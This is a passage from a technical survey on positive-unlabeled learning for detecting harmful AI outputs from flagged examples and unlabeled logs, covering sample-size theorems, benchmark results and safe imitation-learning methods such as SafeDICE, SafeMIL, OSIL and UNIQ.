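If A contains only positives and B is an ordinary pool, then θ_A = 1 and θ_B = π, and the formula reduces to the unbiased PU risk, πA⁺ − πA⁻ + B⁻. Like the PU risk, the general formula can become negative when a network overfits, so Asano and colleagues turn negative values into small positive ones. Nearly random labels are a problem because they make θ_A and θ_B almost equal, and the division in the formula then magnifies every sampling error.

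One of the six datasets Asano and colleagues used contains 164,236 answers to questions from the SafeRLHF collection. The task is to classify each answer as safe ("positive") or unsafe, and 47.6% are safe. Supervised training with all the correct labels reached 93.2% accuracy. Asano and colleagues' method started from a language model's labels, and the paper's curves show its accuracy rising steadily over five rounds. The curves also show that three alternatives failed to learn the task. One trained on the labels as if they were correct, another kept only confident labels, and the third learned features of each class from a small labeled set.

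The method needs values for π, θ_A and θ_B. On the safety data, estimates from only 50 labeled examples worked about as well as the true values, but about half of those examples were positive. In the chatbot log, a random 50 outputs would contain one harmful output on average, which is far too few to estimate the share of harm in either set. The developer would need to review a separate sample from each set, with a large one from the set the model classified as safe.

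The method also makes its own version of the SCAR assumption, since its formula requires the positives in sets A and B to have the same distribution, and likewise the negatives. A language model that recognizes nearly all abuse but misses false reassurances breaks this requirement. The smaller model then learns from set B that false reassurances are safe. The method can remove random mistakes, but relabeling repeats this systematic one in every round.

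### Requirements and benchmark results

The methods trade one kind of outside knowledge for another.

| Method | Needs π? | Needs SCAR? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool treated as safe | Only to set a threshold | Yes, though the ranking also survives if clearer harms attract more flags | The classifier doesn't memorize the flags |
| uPU and nnPU | Yes | Yes | None beyond these two |
| CVIR and (TED)ⁿ | CVIR does; (TED)ⁿ estimates it | Yes | Little overlap between the classes |
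| Dist-PU | Yes | Yes | Little overlap between the classes |
| Variational PU | No | Yes | Some outputs are certainly harmful |
| NcPU | No | Yes | Ways to alter an example without changing its class |
| Iterative relabeling | Yes, and the share in each set | Uses no flags, but the model's errors must be random within each class | The two sets differ clearly in their shares |

The methods' results are harder to compare because most papers use their own test conditions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blame differences in data generation, settings and measures for findings that others cannot reproduce (*PU-Bench*). Wang and colleagues ran 17 methods under one protocol and found that none was best overall, though some of the oldest did well. The table shows the percent accuracy of five of these methods, with each image dataset divided into positives and negatives in two ways. For all five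 except CVIR, the researchers put the labeled examples back into the pool.

| Method | CIFAR-10, first split | CIFAR-10, second split | ImageNette, first split | ImageNette, second split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uPU | 85.9 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| nnPU | 85.5 | 77.7 | 76.5 | 74.4 |
| CVIR | 85.5 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 76.6 |
| Dist-PU | 87.1 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 60.4 |
| Variational PU | 86.4 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 76.3 |

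Dist-PU had the best result of all 17 methods on the first split and the worst of these five on the other three. uPU almost equaled nnPU, although it was more than 20 points behind in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The gap was probably smaller here because Wang and colleagues saved copies of each network during training and kept the one that did best on held-out PU data, which can limit the effect of late overfitting. They chose the copy using the true or an estimated π.

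Returning the labeled examples to the pool sometimes mattered more than the choice of method. On the first ImageNette split, variational PU reached 77.5% with this step and 56.4% without it. Variational PU doesn't take π as input, but it still assumes that the pool has the same mixture of classes as the data it will later classify.

In these tests, about half of the examples were positive, so a classifier that labeled everything safe would be about 50% accurate. On the chatbot log it would be 98% accurate, and raising accuracy by even one percentage point would mean correcting 1,000 decisions out of 100,000.

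## How many examples are needed, and when learning is impossible

Unlike a benchmark result, a theorem covers every dataset that meets its assumptions, and it can also show that no method would succeed. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) prove such theorems in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples – Finite size sample bounds* for the case where the developer doesn't know π.

The number of examples needed depends on which rules the developer considers. A rule marks some outputs as harmful and the rest as safe. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a set of rules is. It is the size of the largest group of outputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. Rules of the form "harmful if the toxicity score exceeds t" have d = 1. They can label one output either way, but given two outputs with different scores, they can't label the lower one harmful and the higher one safe.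 Linear rules on m features have d = m + 1.

A problem is realizable if some rule in the set makes no errors. In the agnostic case there may be no such rule, and the aim is to do nearly as well as the best rule in the set. Suppose the rules for the chatbot log can use only the three categories from earlier sections (insults, medical reassurances and other outputs). The best rule then marks only the insults and misses the false reassurances, which gives it an error of 1%, so the problem is agnostic. It would become realizable if the rules could also use the symptoms that users describe and these were enough to tell false reassurances from true ones.

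### What the pool adds to the flags

In a realizable problem, a developer with flags but no pool can take all the rules that cover every flag and mark exactly the outputs that all of those rules mark. With a single toxicity score, this means marking everything above the lowest flagged score, which works once there are enough flags.

Flagged examples alone are not enough to learn linear rules on two scores. Suppose the scores place a thousand kinds of output at different points on a circle, so that a straight line can separate any one kind from the rest. One kind is safe and makes up a tenth of all outputs, while the other 999 are harmful and equally common. Two hundred flags cover at most 200 harmful kinds, and any of the at least 800 remaining kinds could be the safe one. A pool of unlabeled outputs solves the problem because the safe kind accounts for one output in ten, and each harmful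 kind for fewer than one in a thousand.

Mansouri and Ben-David prove that a set of rules contains patterns like this of every size exactly when it cannot be learned from flags alone. For these sets, the number of unlabeled outputs needed grows at least as fast as 1/ε, where ε is the error the developer will accept.

The task is harder still if the final filter must belong to the original set of rules. For example, the region that all linear candidates mark as harmful is usually a polygon, which no single linear rule describes. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for success. The set must have a finite VC dimension and, for any flags, must provide a short list of candidates such that each output the flags don't force to be harmful is marked harmful by only a small fraction of the list. The learner then picks a candidate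 from the list at random, and for some sets of rules, every method without a random choice fails.

### Covering every flag and as little of the pool as possible

With a pool, a realizable problem and SCAR, the method of Liu, Lee and colleagues from the first section is sufficient: choose the candidate that marks the fewest outputs in the pool. The argument has three steps:

1. A rule that misses much of the harm would probably miss at least one flagged output. The rules that cover every flag therefore miss little harm.
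2. The perfect rule covers every flag, so it is one of the candidates. The chosen rule marks no more of the pool than the perfect rule does.
3. If the chosen rule marks some safe outputs, it must leave out at least as many harmful ones to keep its total that low. Since it misses few harmful outputs, it also raises few false alarms.

The argument does not depend on π. In the chatbot log, a rule that misses a tenth of the harm has a chance of 0.9²⁰⁰, or about seven in ten billion, of covering all 200 flags. Even with 70 million rules to choose from, the chance that any rule this bad covers all 200 is below 5%.

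For infinite sets of rules, the VC dimension d replaces this count. The developer needs on the order of d/ε flagged outputs and d/ε unlabeled ones, apart from a logarithmic factor. Mansouri and Ben-David show that no method can succeed with substantially fewer flags in the worst case, which in their proof is a pool where almost everything is harmful. When harm is rare, the fraction η of harm that the rule misses is a more useful measure. The same three steps then require about d/η flagged outputs and d/(πη) unlabeled ones. With π = 2% and η = 10%, these are 10d and 500d, before constants and logarithms, so rarer harm increases the number of unlabeled outputs needed but not the number of flagged ones.

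The VC dimension of a large neural network is far above 200, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a network trained on 200 flagged examples. Networks often do well anyway, as the benchmarks in the previous section show, but this theory does not explain why.

### When flags cover some harms thinly

Under SAR, the number of flags needed depends on how thinly they cover the least-covered part of the harm. Mansouri and Ben-David measure this with a weight ratio, r. They take each region where two rules disagree and divide its share of the flagged set by its share of all harm, and r is the smallest result. Under SCAR, r = 1. In the biased version of the chatbot log, where people flagged 190 abusive replies and 10 false reassurances, the false reassurances are half of the harm but only 5% of the flagged set, so r = 0.1.

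The number of flagged outputs needed then grows as d/(rε), ten times as many in this example, while the requirement for the pool stays the same. A rule that misses 200 of the false reassurances misses a tenth of all harmful outputs. Only 1% of flags fall on the outputs it misses, so it has a 13% chance of covering all 200 flags, compared with seven in ten billion under SCAR. Reducing the chance to that level would take about 2,100 flags, more than the number of harmful outputs in the log.

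More data still helps here, whereas the SCAR-based estimates of π stayed wrong however long the log was. It helps because this method uses flags only to eliminate rules and ignores how often each kind of harm appears among the flags. One flagged answer about a heart attack eliminates every rule that would miss it. The developer can run the method without knowing r, but can't tell whether there are enough flags.

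If nobody flags some kind of harm, r is zero and there is no guarantee. The method will even tend to leave that harm unmarked, because it selects the rule that marks the fewest pool outputs. The exception is when every rule in the set that covers the flagged harm also covers the unflagged kind. All candidates then classify the unflagged harm the same way, and r can stay above zero.

In *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption*, Coudray, Keribin and colleagues (2022) prove error bounds under SAR and a lower bound showing that these are almost optimal. Mansouri and Ben-David note that this work covers agnostic problems but assumes π is known.

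### Choosing which outputs to review

A developer who needs more flags can pay reviewers to find them. If 2% of outputs are harmful and reviewers reading random outputs recognize half of those, they will find one harmful output per 100 they read, so another 200 flags would take about 20,000 readings. Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David (2026) point out in *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* that random review always multiplies the number of readings needed by 1/π, where π is the fraction of outputs that are harmful. Here that factor is 50.

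Their alternative sends reviewers only the outputs on which the remaining candidate rules disagree. Each confirmed harm eliminates the candidates that missed it. If π is known, the method also drops every rule that marks clearly more than a share π of the pool, which ensures that a reasonable fraction of the reviewed outputs are harmful. The number of reviews then grows with the logarithm of 1/ε instead of with 1/ε. If π is unknown, the method has to narrow down its value and estimate how often reviewers recognize harm. This adds a term proportional to 1/π² to the bound on the number of reviews, and 1/π² is 2,500 when π = 2%.

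The theorem assumes that a perfect rule exists and that no single output recurs with positive probability. Stock replies would violate the second assumption. The theorem also assumes that a reviewer's silence is uninformative, so the method does not use "safe" verdicts even when they are reliable.

### When no rule is perfect

A method that covers every flag can do badly in an agnostic problem. If the method has only three categories, one flagged medical answer makes it mark all 5,000 medical reassurances. This produces 4,000 false alarms and an error of 4%, compared with 1% for the best rule and 2% for a rule that marks nothing.

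The developer therefore has to weigh flagged examples the rule misses against pool outputs it marks as harmful, and the right weight depends on π. If π is known, the unbiased PU risk gives the weight. Both samples must then grow as d/ε², so halving ε, the error allowed beyond that of the best rule, quadruples the data needed. Mansouri and Ben-David prove a nearly matching lower bound for pools that are half harmful.

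Rare harm again needs fewer flags than this suggests. In the error bound of *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning* (2016), the terms for the flagged set are multiplied by π, but the terms for the pool are not. With 200 flags, 100,000 unlabeled outputs, π = 2% and 95% confidence, chance variation in the flags adds 0.8 percentage points to the bound, and chance variation in the pool adds 0.9. Other terms, for the flexibility of the rules, add more. The bound is too weak to be useful for the chatbot, because a rule that marks nothing already has an error rate within one percentage point of the best category rule's.

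### Why an unknown π can make learning impossible

If π is unknown and no rule is perfect, Mansouri and Ben-David prove that no learner can guarantee an error below

max(π, 1 − π)/min(π, 1 − π)

times that of the best rule, even under SCAR and with unlimited data. At π = 2% this factor is 0.98/0.02, or 49.

The proof needs only one output. Suppose an assistant always gives the same answer, explaining which cleaning products produce toxic gas when mixed. One rule labels this answer harmful and another labels it safe. In one world, 2% of the people who receive it intend harm, and in a second world, 98% do. The unlabeled pool and the flagged set contain only copies of the answer in both worlds, so the data are identical. A learner that chooses "safe" has an error of 2% in the first world and 98% in the second, and a learner that chooses "harmful" has the reverse. The best rule in each world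 has an error of 2%, so either choice leads to 49 times the best error in one of them. Knowing the best achievable error doesn't help, because it is the same in both worlds.

This is an extreme failure of irreducibility, because safe and harmful outputs have the same distribution. A developer whose pool is 2% harmful can get an error of only 2% by always answering "safe", and no rule does better in the proof's first world, so the theorem doesn't imply that this developer must accept 49 times the best error. The learner fails only if most outputs are in fact harmful. A chatbot developer could usually rule that out by reading ten random outputs, unless harm depends on something the reader can't see, as it does with the cleaning products.

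A smaller ambiguity remains in the chatbot log. Under SCAR, the data from the three categories fit any π from 0.2% to 2%, depending on how many of the insults are harmless lines for plays. Marking the insults gives an error of 1% at either end, while marking nothing gives 0.2% at the lower end and 2% at the upper end. The wrong choice multiplies the error by five at the lower end and by two at the upper end. Both factors are far less than 49, but more data of the same kind would not reveal which choice is wrong.

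### The cost of a wrong estimate of π

Mansouri and Ben-David also analyze a method that works with an imperfect estimate. It chooses the rule with the smallest value of

(share of the pool marked) + γ × (share of flagged outputs missed).

The developer sets γ to twice the estimate of π, which reproduces the unbiased PU risk when the estimate is right. Under SCAR and with enough data, the error is at most c times that of the best rule, plus a small sampling term, where c is the larger of (γ − π)/π and its inverse. The table applies this bound to the chatbot log, where the true π is 2% and the best category rule has an error of 1%.

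| Estimate of π | γ | Guaranteed factor | What the chosen rule marks | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 49 | Insults and all medical reassurances | 4% |
| 3% | 0.06 | 2 | Insults | 1% |
| 2% | 0.04 | 1 | Insults | 1% |
| 1.5% | 0.03 | 2 | Insults | 1% |
| 1% | 0.02 | No guarantee | Insults or nothing (a tie) | 1% or 2% |

Setting γ = 1 achieves the factor of 49 without an estimate of π, so the impossibility result can't be made stronger. The other rows show that underestimating π is riskier than overestimating it. The guaranteed error doubles if the estimate is 50% too high or only 25% too low. It triples if the estimate is twice π, but an estimate of half π removes the guarantee.

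The insults illustrate the reason. Marking them raises the first term by 0.01, because they make up 1% of the pool, and lowers the second term by γ/2, because they account for half of the flags. At γ = 0.02 these changes cancel, so the method gains nothing by marking outputs that are certainly harmful. With any lower estimate, it marks nothing. An estimate of 1.05%, like the one biased flagging produced earlier, would give a factor of about 19 even if the flags were representative.

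The guarantee is pessimistic for this log, where every estimate between 1% and 5% leads to the best rule. Mansouri and Ben-David give a version for unrepresentative flags. It adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the flagged set and the true distribution of harm, and more data doesn't reduce this penalty.

### Flags and pools from another source

Testers who try to provoke harm may collect outputs that never occur in ordinary use. These flagged examples can mislead the learner, because the rule that is perfect on the pool may not cover them. Mansouri and Ben-David show that the number of examples needed to choose between just two rules can then be on the order of the square root of the number of possible outputs, even if r is 1/2 and at least half of the pool is harmful.

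A guarantee is possible again under the assumption that outputs close together in feature space have the same label. The method divides the space into small boxes, discards each flagged output whose box contains no pool output, and then applies the earlier rule-covering method. The pool must include an output from every box that contains a meaningful amount of harm. With ten features scaled from 0 to 1 and a margin of 0.5 between the classes, there are about 100 million boxes.

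The pool can also come from the wrong source. After an update, for example, a developer might have flagged outputs from the new model but only the old model's log as a pool. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, show that learning is still possible in a realizable problem if whatever is rare in the old pool is also fairly rare in the new model's outputs. Formally, for every kind of output,

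new share ≤ (1/σ) × (old share)^(1/q),

where σ is at most 1 and q at least 1. If half of the pool comes from the new model and half from anywhere else, the condition holds with σ = 1/2 and q = 1. The number of examples needed grows as d/(εσ)^(2q), which is 4d/ε² for this mixed pool. With q = 2, halving the acceptable error multiplies the requirement by 16. If the new model produces a kind of answer that the old one never gave, the condition fails and so does the guarantee.

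The usual method can choose the wrong rule when the unlabeled outputs come from an older model. Suppose the old log contains 1,000 real insults and 10,000 insulting lines for plays. Rule A marks all insulting wording, while rule B leaves out the lines for plays but wrongly marks 3,000 recipes. Rule A is perfect for the new model, which no longer writes insulting lines for plays. But it marks 11,000 outputs in the old log and rule B marks only 4,000, so the method, which prefers the rule that marks fewer, chooses B.

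Lee and colleagues repeat the selection, each time keeping only the part of the pool where the previous rule could still be wrong. Since rule B covers the flags, the outputs it leaves unmarked are mostly safe, so the next round uses the 4,000 it marks. Among those, rule A marks only the 1,000 real insults, so the second round selects rule A. The final filter marks an output only if the rules from every round mark it, which here leaves the real insults. The method also works with a short list of possible pools if at least one of them meets the condition, and the developer doesn't have to know which.

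All these theorems concern the number of examples and give little information about computing time, which can be prohibitive when there are many rules to search. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*, study rules that mark an output when k linear scores all pass their thresholds. With m features and an imperfect pool, their algorithm's dependence on m is m^O(log(k/ε)). For a single score, reducing the error ε from 10% to 1% roughly doubles the exponent. In the best earlier bound, the exponent grew as a power of 1/ε. They also prove a matching lower bound for statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through averages. The algorithm requires a known lower limit on π and a normally distributed pool, and the new model's outputs must satisfy Lee and colleagues' condition relative to that pool. There is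 no particular reason to expect features computed from text to be normally distributed.

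## From recognizing harm to a policy that avoids it

A classifier judges an output that already exists, but a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its outputs or actions, has to produce a better one. For example, a perfect harm classifier would reject a chatbot's advice to sleep off chest pain, but the chatbot would still need a policy that leads it to recommend an ambulance.

Training the policy to get low harm scores doesn't solve this, because the easiest way to lower a score may be to produce an output unlike anything in the log, such as gibberish. The classifier has learned only from logged outputs, so its score for such an output means little. The problem is worse in tasks with many steps. A robot that makes one unusual move may end up somewhere no recorded run went, where neither the policy nor the classifier has any training data.

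Most researchers therefore start from imitation learning. They train the policy to copy the pool, which keeps it near familiar behavior, and try to leave out the harmful part. Nearly all of this work uses simulated robots. The pool consists of recorded runs (trajectories), and the flagged set of non-preferred ones.

### Subtracting the flagged behavior

Solving the earlier mixture equation, p = πh + (1 − π)g, for the safe distribution g gives

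g = (p − πh) / (1 − π).

The safe distribution is the pool's distribution minus π times the flagged distribution, rescaled to total 1. The unbiased PU risk applies the same subtraction to average losses. Here, the subtraction defines the behavior the policy should copy.

The developer has no sample from g, but can copy the pool with a weight on each output:

w(x) = g(x)/p(x) = [1 − πh(x)/p(x)] / (1 − π).

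By Bayes' rule, πh(x)/p(x) is the probability that x is harmful. The weight is therefore the probability that x is safe, divided by 1 − π.

In the three-way version of the chatbot log, with representative flags and π = 2%, insults get a weight of 0, medical reassurances 0.82 and other outputs 1.02. A chatbot that copied the log with these weights would never insult anyone. It would give medical reassurances 4.1% of the time instead of 5%, but a fifth of them would still be false, because the categories don't distinguish true reassurances from false ones. Harmful outputs would fall from 2% to 0.8%.

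The identity also shows that the replacement behavior comes from the safe replies in the pool, since the weights shift probability to them from the harmful replies to the same prompt. If every recorded reply to a question is a false reassurance, all the weights for that question are zero, and the data contain no safe reply for the policy to learn.

### SafeDICE: turning the subtraction into weights

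Jang, Kim and colleagues applied the identity to tasks with many steps in *SafeDICE* (2023). They describe behavior by how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting slightly less. The pool, the flagged runs and the safe runs each have such a distribution, so the subtraction works as before. They also considered simply pushing the policy away from the flagged behavior, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two has no upper limit, and maximizing it makes training unstable.

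Their method has five steps:

1. Train a discriminator c to tell flagged steps from pool steps, where a step is a state together with an action. For an ideal discriminator, p/h = 1/c − 1.
2. Set π to the smallest value of 1/c − 1 over the pool.
3. Use c and π to calculate r = log(g/p) for each step.
4. Among all the behavior that some policy could produce, find the behavior closest to g, and calculate the weight that it implies for each step.
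5. Train the policy to copy the pool's actions with these weights.

Step 4 is necessary because a policy can't choose its states freely. It can't be in a room more often than it enters the room, for instance. The resulting weights are proportional to

exp[r + γν(next state) − ν(state)],

where γ is the discount on later steps and ν measures how much safe behavior can follow from a state. A harmless lane change therefore gets a low weight if it leads to a junction where nearly every driver in the pool runs the red light. A chatbot that gives a single reply has no later steps, and the weights reduce to g/p, apart from a factor shared by all replies to the same prompt.

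### How SafeDICE sets π

Jang and colleagues call their method free of hyperparameters, the settings a developer would otherwise have to tune. π needs no tuning because step 2 estimates it, using the ceiling π_max from earlier sections. This ceiling equals the true π only under irreducibility.

If irreducibility fails, the policy becomes too cautious. Suppose again that half of the insults in the chatbot log are lines that users requested for plays, so the true π is 1%. SafeDICE would still set π to 2%, and the chatbot would stop writing insults for plays. Jang and colleagues derive a bound on the total error. If the harmful distribution makes up at most a fraction ε of the safe one, then the estimated and true safe distributions differ by at most ε/(1 + ε) in the probability they assign to any event. Their proof has a sign error in the term 1 − π, and the corrected bound is ε, which is almost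 the same when ε is small.

Biased flags are more dangerous. In the biased version of the chatbot log, medical reassurances make up 5% of both the pool and the flagged set. Their weight is (1 − π)/(1 − π) = 1, whatever value the method gives π, so the chatbot falsely reassures patients as often as before. Jang and colleagues tested biased flags in a small grid world, where the proportions of two kinds of bad route differed between the flagged set and the pool. Their policy avoided both kinds, but the chatbot example shows that the subtraction does not guarantee this.

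The estimate also depends on a single discriminator score, the highest. A highest score of 0.980 gives π = 2%, but 0.995 gives 0.5%, so one overconfident prediction can cancel most of the subtraction. Jang and colleagues limit overconfidence with a penalty that keeps the discriminator smooth, but the penalty's strength must be chosen. They used 0.1, while later comparisons by other researchers used 10. When Jang and colleagues tried fixed values of π between 0 and 0.8 on one task, none worked as well as the estimate.

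Their experiments used 2,000 to 5,000 unlabeled runs and 10 to 80 flagged ones. The simulator assigns a cost when the robot breaks a safety rule, for example by moving its joints too fast or touching an obstacle. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the trained policy exceeded the cost limit. DWBC is an older method that trains a classifier with the PU risk and imitates each step with a weight proportional to its estimated safety. COptiDICE uses the true costs and rewards, which the other methods are not given.

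| Task | Copying the pool | DWBC | SafeDICE | COptiDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 48 | 47 | 34 | 6 |
| Walker | 22 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Quadruped | 38 | 34 | 24 | 16 |
| Goal | 38 | 31 | 21 | 32 |
| Button | 49 | 47 | 30 | 58 |

Of the methods without access to costs, SafeDICE was the safest on every task, even though the researchers gave DWBC the best of eight values for its π. On Walker, SafeDICE also beat the alternatives with 5 to 50 flagged runs, and with pools that were 20% to 80% unsafe runs. But its violation rate came near zero only on Walker. On Button its return, the total reward for doing the task, was 71% of the reference level, compared with 89% for copying the pool. Jang and colleagues regard SafeDICE's lower return as the right result, because the safe runs on that task earned much less reward than the unsafe ones.

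### SafeMIL: comparing bags of trajectories

*SafeMIL* avoids estimating π by learning which steps are costly from comparisons between groups of runs. One could assume that every flagged run is worse than every pool run and train a cost model on such pairs. But a pool run may be just as unsafe as the flagged one. SafeMIL therefore compares "bags" of K runs:

1. Draw K runs from the flagged set and K from the pool.
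2. Let a network predict a cost for each step, and average the total predicted cost over the runs in each bag.
3. Train the network to give the flagged bag the higher average.
4. Copy the pool, giving each run a weight that falls exponentially with its predicted cost.

The chance that a pool bag contains at least one safe run is 1 − π^K, where π is the unsafe share of the pool and K is the number of runs in the bag. If 80% of the pool is unsafe, this chance is 20% for a single run, 83% for a bag of eight, and practically 100% for the bags of 128 used in the experiments. If all unsafe runs have about the same cost, one safe run is enough to bring the pool bag's average cost below the flagged bag's. Bags add little when harm is rare, as in the chatbot log, where a single output is already safe 98% of the time.

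The method needs no value for π because it uses only which of two averages is larger. It also works when parts of a flagged run are harmless. This matters because the researchers train on segments of 5 or 10 steps, and a segment from a flagged run may contain only good driving. Over a large bag, flagged segments still have a higher average cost.

The experiments covered six control tasks, each with 50 flagged runs, 200 unlabeled runs and five random seeds. In three tasks a robot must move fast without exceeding a speed limit, and in the other three it must navigate around hazards. The table shows the average cost of each trained policy minus the cost of COptiDICE, which is given the true costs, so a policy at zero is as safe as COptiDICE. T-REX-WBC learns from pairs of one flagged and one unlabeled run, much like SafeMIL with bags of one run.

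| Task | Copying the pool | DWBC | T-REX-WBC | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 14.7 | 18.9 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 118.4 | 60.4 | 142.6 | 10.2 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 44.6 | 25.7 | 41.0 | 0.9 |
| Circle | 83.4 | 84.7 | 4.8 | 65.4 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 10.3 | 15.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| Button | −10.7 | −15.4 | −15.1 | −11.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was clearly the safest on the three speed tasks and kept 87% to 99% of COptiDICE's return. On Circle, where a robot must drive around a central area without crossing boundaries, T-REX-WBC was much safer than SafeMIL, with an excess cost of 4.8 against 39.2, although its return was slightly lower. On Button, SafeMIL had the highest average cost of the five methods, but most of the differences were within the margin of error.

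The paper summarizes these results as a median performance 3.7 times better than the best baseline. That figure is hard to interpret because it is a ratio of costs after subtracting COptiDICE's cost, and on Button the resulting values are negative. The evidence for large bags is mixed, since they improved safety on Swimmer but did slightly worse on Goal than bags of one or eight runs.

The data make the task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers took non-preferred runs from the top quarter of total cost and preferred runs from the bottom quarter, leaving out the middle half, which created a wide gap between the two classes. On Walker, the preferred runs had an average cost of 12 and the non-preferred ones 325. A chatbot log has no such gap, because it contains mildly rude replies as well as abuse, and reassurances that are only slightly too confident. The flagged runs also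 represent the harm fairly well, because they come from the same top quarter as the unsafe runs in the pool.

### OSIL: harm as a matter of degree

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), who also developed SafeMIL, argue in *OSIL* that real behavior covers a range of costs, and they object to the assumption that the pool contains only low-cost and high-cost behavior. Their pool contains every recorded run with a high enough reward, whatever its cost, and they draw 50 flagged runs from the most costly 30%.

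The subtraction identity still holds for such a pool, but the remainder changes its meaning. If people flag only the worst abuse, then subtracting it leaves milder insults in g, and the policy copies them as safe behavior. OSIL instead learns a cost for each step and makes the policy reduce it:

1. Train a cost model to give flagged segments a higher total cost than pool segments. An additional loss gives steps from the same segment similar internal representations.
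2. Estimate the long-run cost of each action, including the costs of later steps under the current policy.
3. Train the policy to copy the pool while penalizing its long-run cost.
4. Increase the penalty when the policy's own choices look more costly than the recorded ones, and reduce it when they look safer.

SafeDICE and SafeMIL only reweight recorded actions. OSIL's policy can also move toward an action that the pool rarely contains if the cost model rates it as safe, though copying the pool limits how far it moves. Burnwal and colleagues prove that the policy's return stays close to that of the recorded behavior if the policy is similar to that behavior in every state. In practice, their method ensures this similarity only on average over the pool. They warn that in states the pool covers poorly, the policy may "hallucinate" actions and diverge from the recorded behavior.

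On the six tasks used to test SafeMIL, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times as safe as the best of four alternatives, which did not include SafeMIL. SafeDICE did about as badly as plain copying on most tasks, which Burnwal and colleagues attribute to its two-group assumption. On the speed tasks, OSIL performed almost as well with learned costs as with the true ones. On Circle, it still beat the alternatives when a fifth of the flags were wrong, but its performance declined as that share rose to half.

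The method depends on flagged examples that cover the harm well. On Circle, OSIL became less safe as the researchers reduced the flagged set from 50 runs to 5. In another test on Circle and Goal, they filled part of the flagged set with runs that had failed at the task, which left fewer examples of unsafe behavior. None of the methods they tested produced a safe policy. An agent can earn a low reward by standing still, circling or driving in any wrong direction, so a small flagged set can't cover all these failures and the safety violations too. Burnwal and colleagues add that if the flagged set lacks an important kind of harm, the agent may not learn to avoid it.

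### UNIQ: moving away from flagged behavior

*UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) criticizes SafeDICE for a different reason: after the subtraction, SafeDICE imitates whatever is left of the pool, whose quality is unknown. UNIQ maximizes a statistical distance between the policy and the flagged behavior, with a regularizing term. It learns a reward function that is low for flagged steps and high elsewhere, along with a policy that earns a high reward. About fifty flagged runs are too few to estimate the average reward of flagged behavior well, so UNIQ calculates this average over the pool, weighting each step by h/p.

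In the last stage, Hoang and colleagues return to imitation, training the policy to copy the pool's actions with larger weights on those with higher estimated value. They don't let the policy simply choose the actions with the highest estimated value, because such estimates are often too high for actions that the data do not contain.

The table shows their results when half of the recorded runs in the pool were safe, meaning that they came from a policy trained to respect the cost limit.

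| Task | Cost limit | Cost: safe runs | Cost: SafeDICE | Cost: UNIQ | Return: safe runs | Return: SafeDICE | Return: UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 25 | 22.3 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 20.7 |
| Car-Goal | 25 | 21.0 | 36.4 | 15.4 | 25.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 |
| Point-Button | 25 | 24.4 | 66.5 | 12.2 | 15.6 | 23.0 | 8.8 |
| Car-Button | 50 | 51.6 | 116.2 | 35.9 | 4.1 | 11.8 | 2.3 |

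UNIQ kept the average cost below the limit on all four tasks, and SafeDICE did so on none. But UNIQ's return was lower than that of the safe runs, by almost half on the two Button tasks. The policy gave up useful behavior that appears in the pool at costs within or close to the limit. Hoang and colleagues explain that avoiding the undesired actions left no options with a high return. A policy can avoid harm by doing very little, just as a chatbot can avoid giving false reassurance by refusing every medical question.

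In their experiments, the result depends on the quality of the pool, although they state that in theory it doesn't. When they cut the number of safe runs on Car-Goal from 1,600 to 100 and kept 1,600 unsafe ones, UNIQ's cost rose from 15.4 to 53.1, about twice the limit and hardly better than SafeDICE's 55.5. The final policy still copies actions from the pool, and few of those actions were safe.

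Hoang and colleagues note another limitation, that a flagged run may contain good actions. For example, a drive that ends with a red-light violation is mostly ordinary driving. This affects subtraction less, because ordinary driving is also common in the pool and so keeps most of its weight.

### The same subtraction for image generators

*Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation* applies the identity to models that generate images. A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise added to an image. Its error ℓ(x) is low for images it can generate easily. Ordinary training lowers this error on the whole pool, including the sensitive images hidden in it.

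Simply training the model to raise its error ℓ on flagged images could ruin it, because the error has no upper limit and training could increase it forever. The researchers therefore treat exp(−ℓ) as the probability that an image is normal, which turns the generator into a classifier as well. The loss for a normal image is then ℓ, as usual, and the loss for a sensitive one is −log(1 − exp(−ℓ)). This second loss is 2.35 at an error of 0.1, 0.46 at an error of 1 and only 0.05 at an error of 3, so raising the error further barely reduces the loss.

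With these two losses, the researchers can use the PU risk with nnPU's correction, so training needs no images labeled as normal.

In the main experiments, one class of images counted as sensitive and made up 9% of the pool. The table shows the percentage of generated images that a separate classifier labeled sensitive. The "flags only" model also learned to avoid the flagged images but treated the whole pool as normal. The last two columns give the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the generated images are from real normal ones, so lower is better.

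| Data and sensitive class | Sensitive: ordinary | Sensitive: flags only | Sensitive: PU | FID: ordinary | FID: PU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd digits | 9.6 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, animals | 23.8 | 24.0 | 15.8 | 34.4 | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-10, animals, fine-tuned | 25.9 | 23.7 | 14.2 | 26.7 | 19.0 |
| CelebA, women, fine-tuned | 13.4 | 13.2 | 2.7 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| CelebA, men, fine-tuned | 9.5 | 9.3 | 5.8 | 30.5 | 39.1 |

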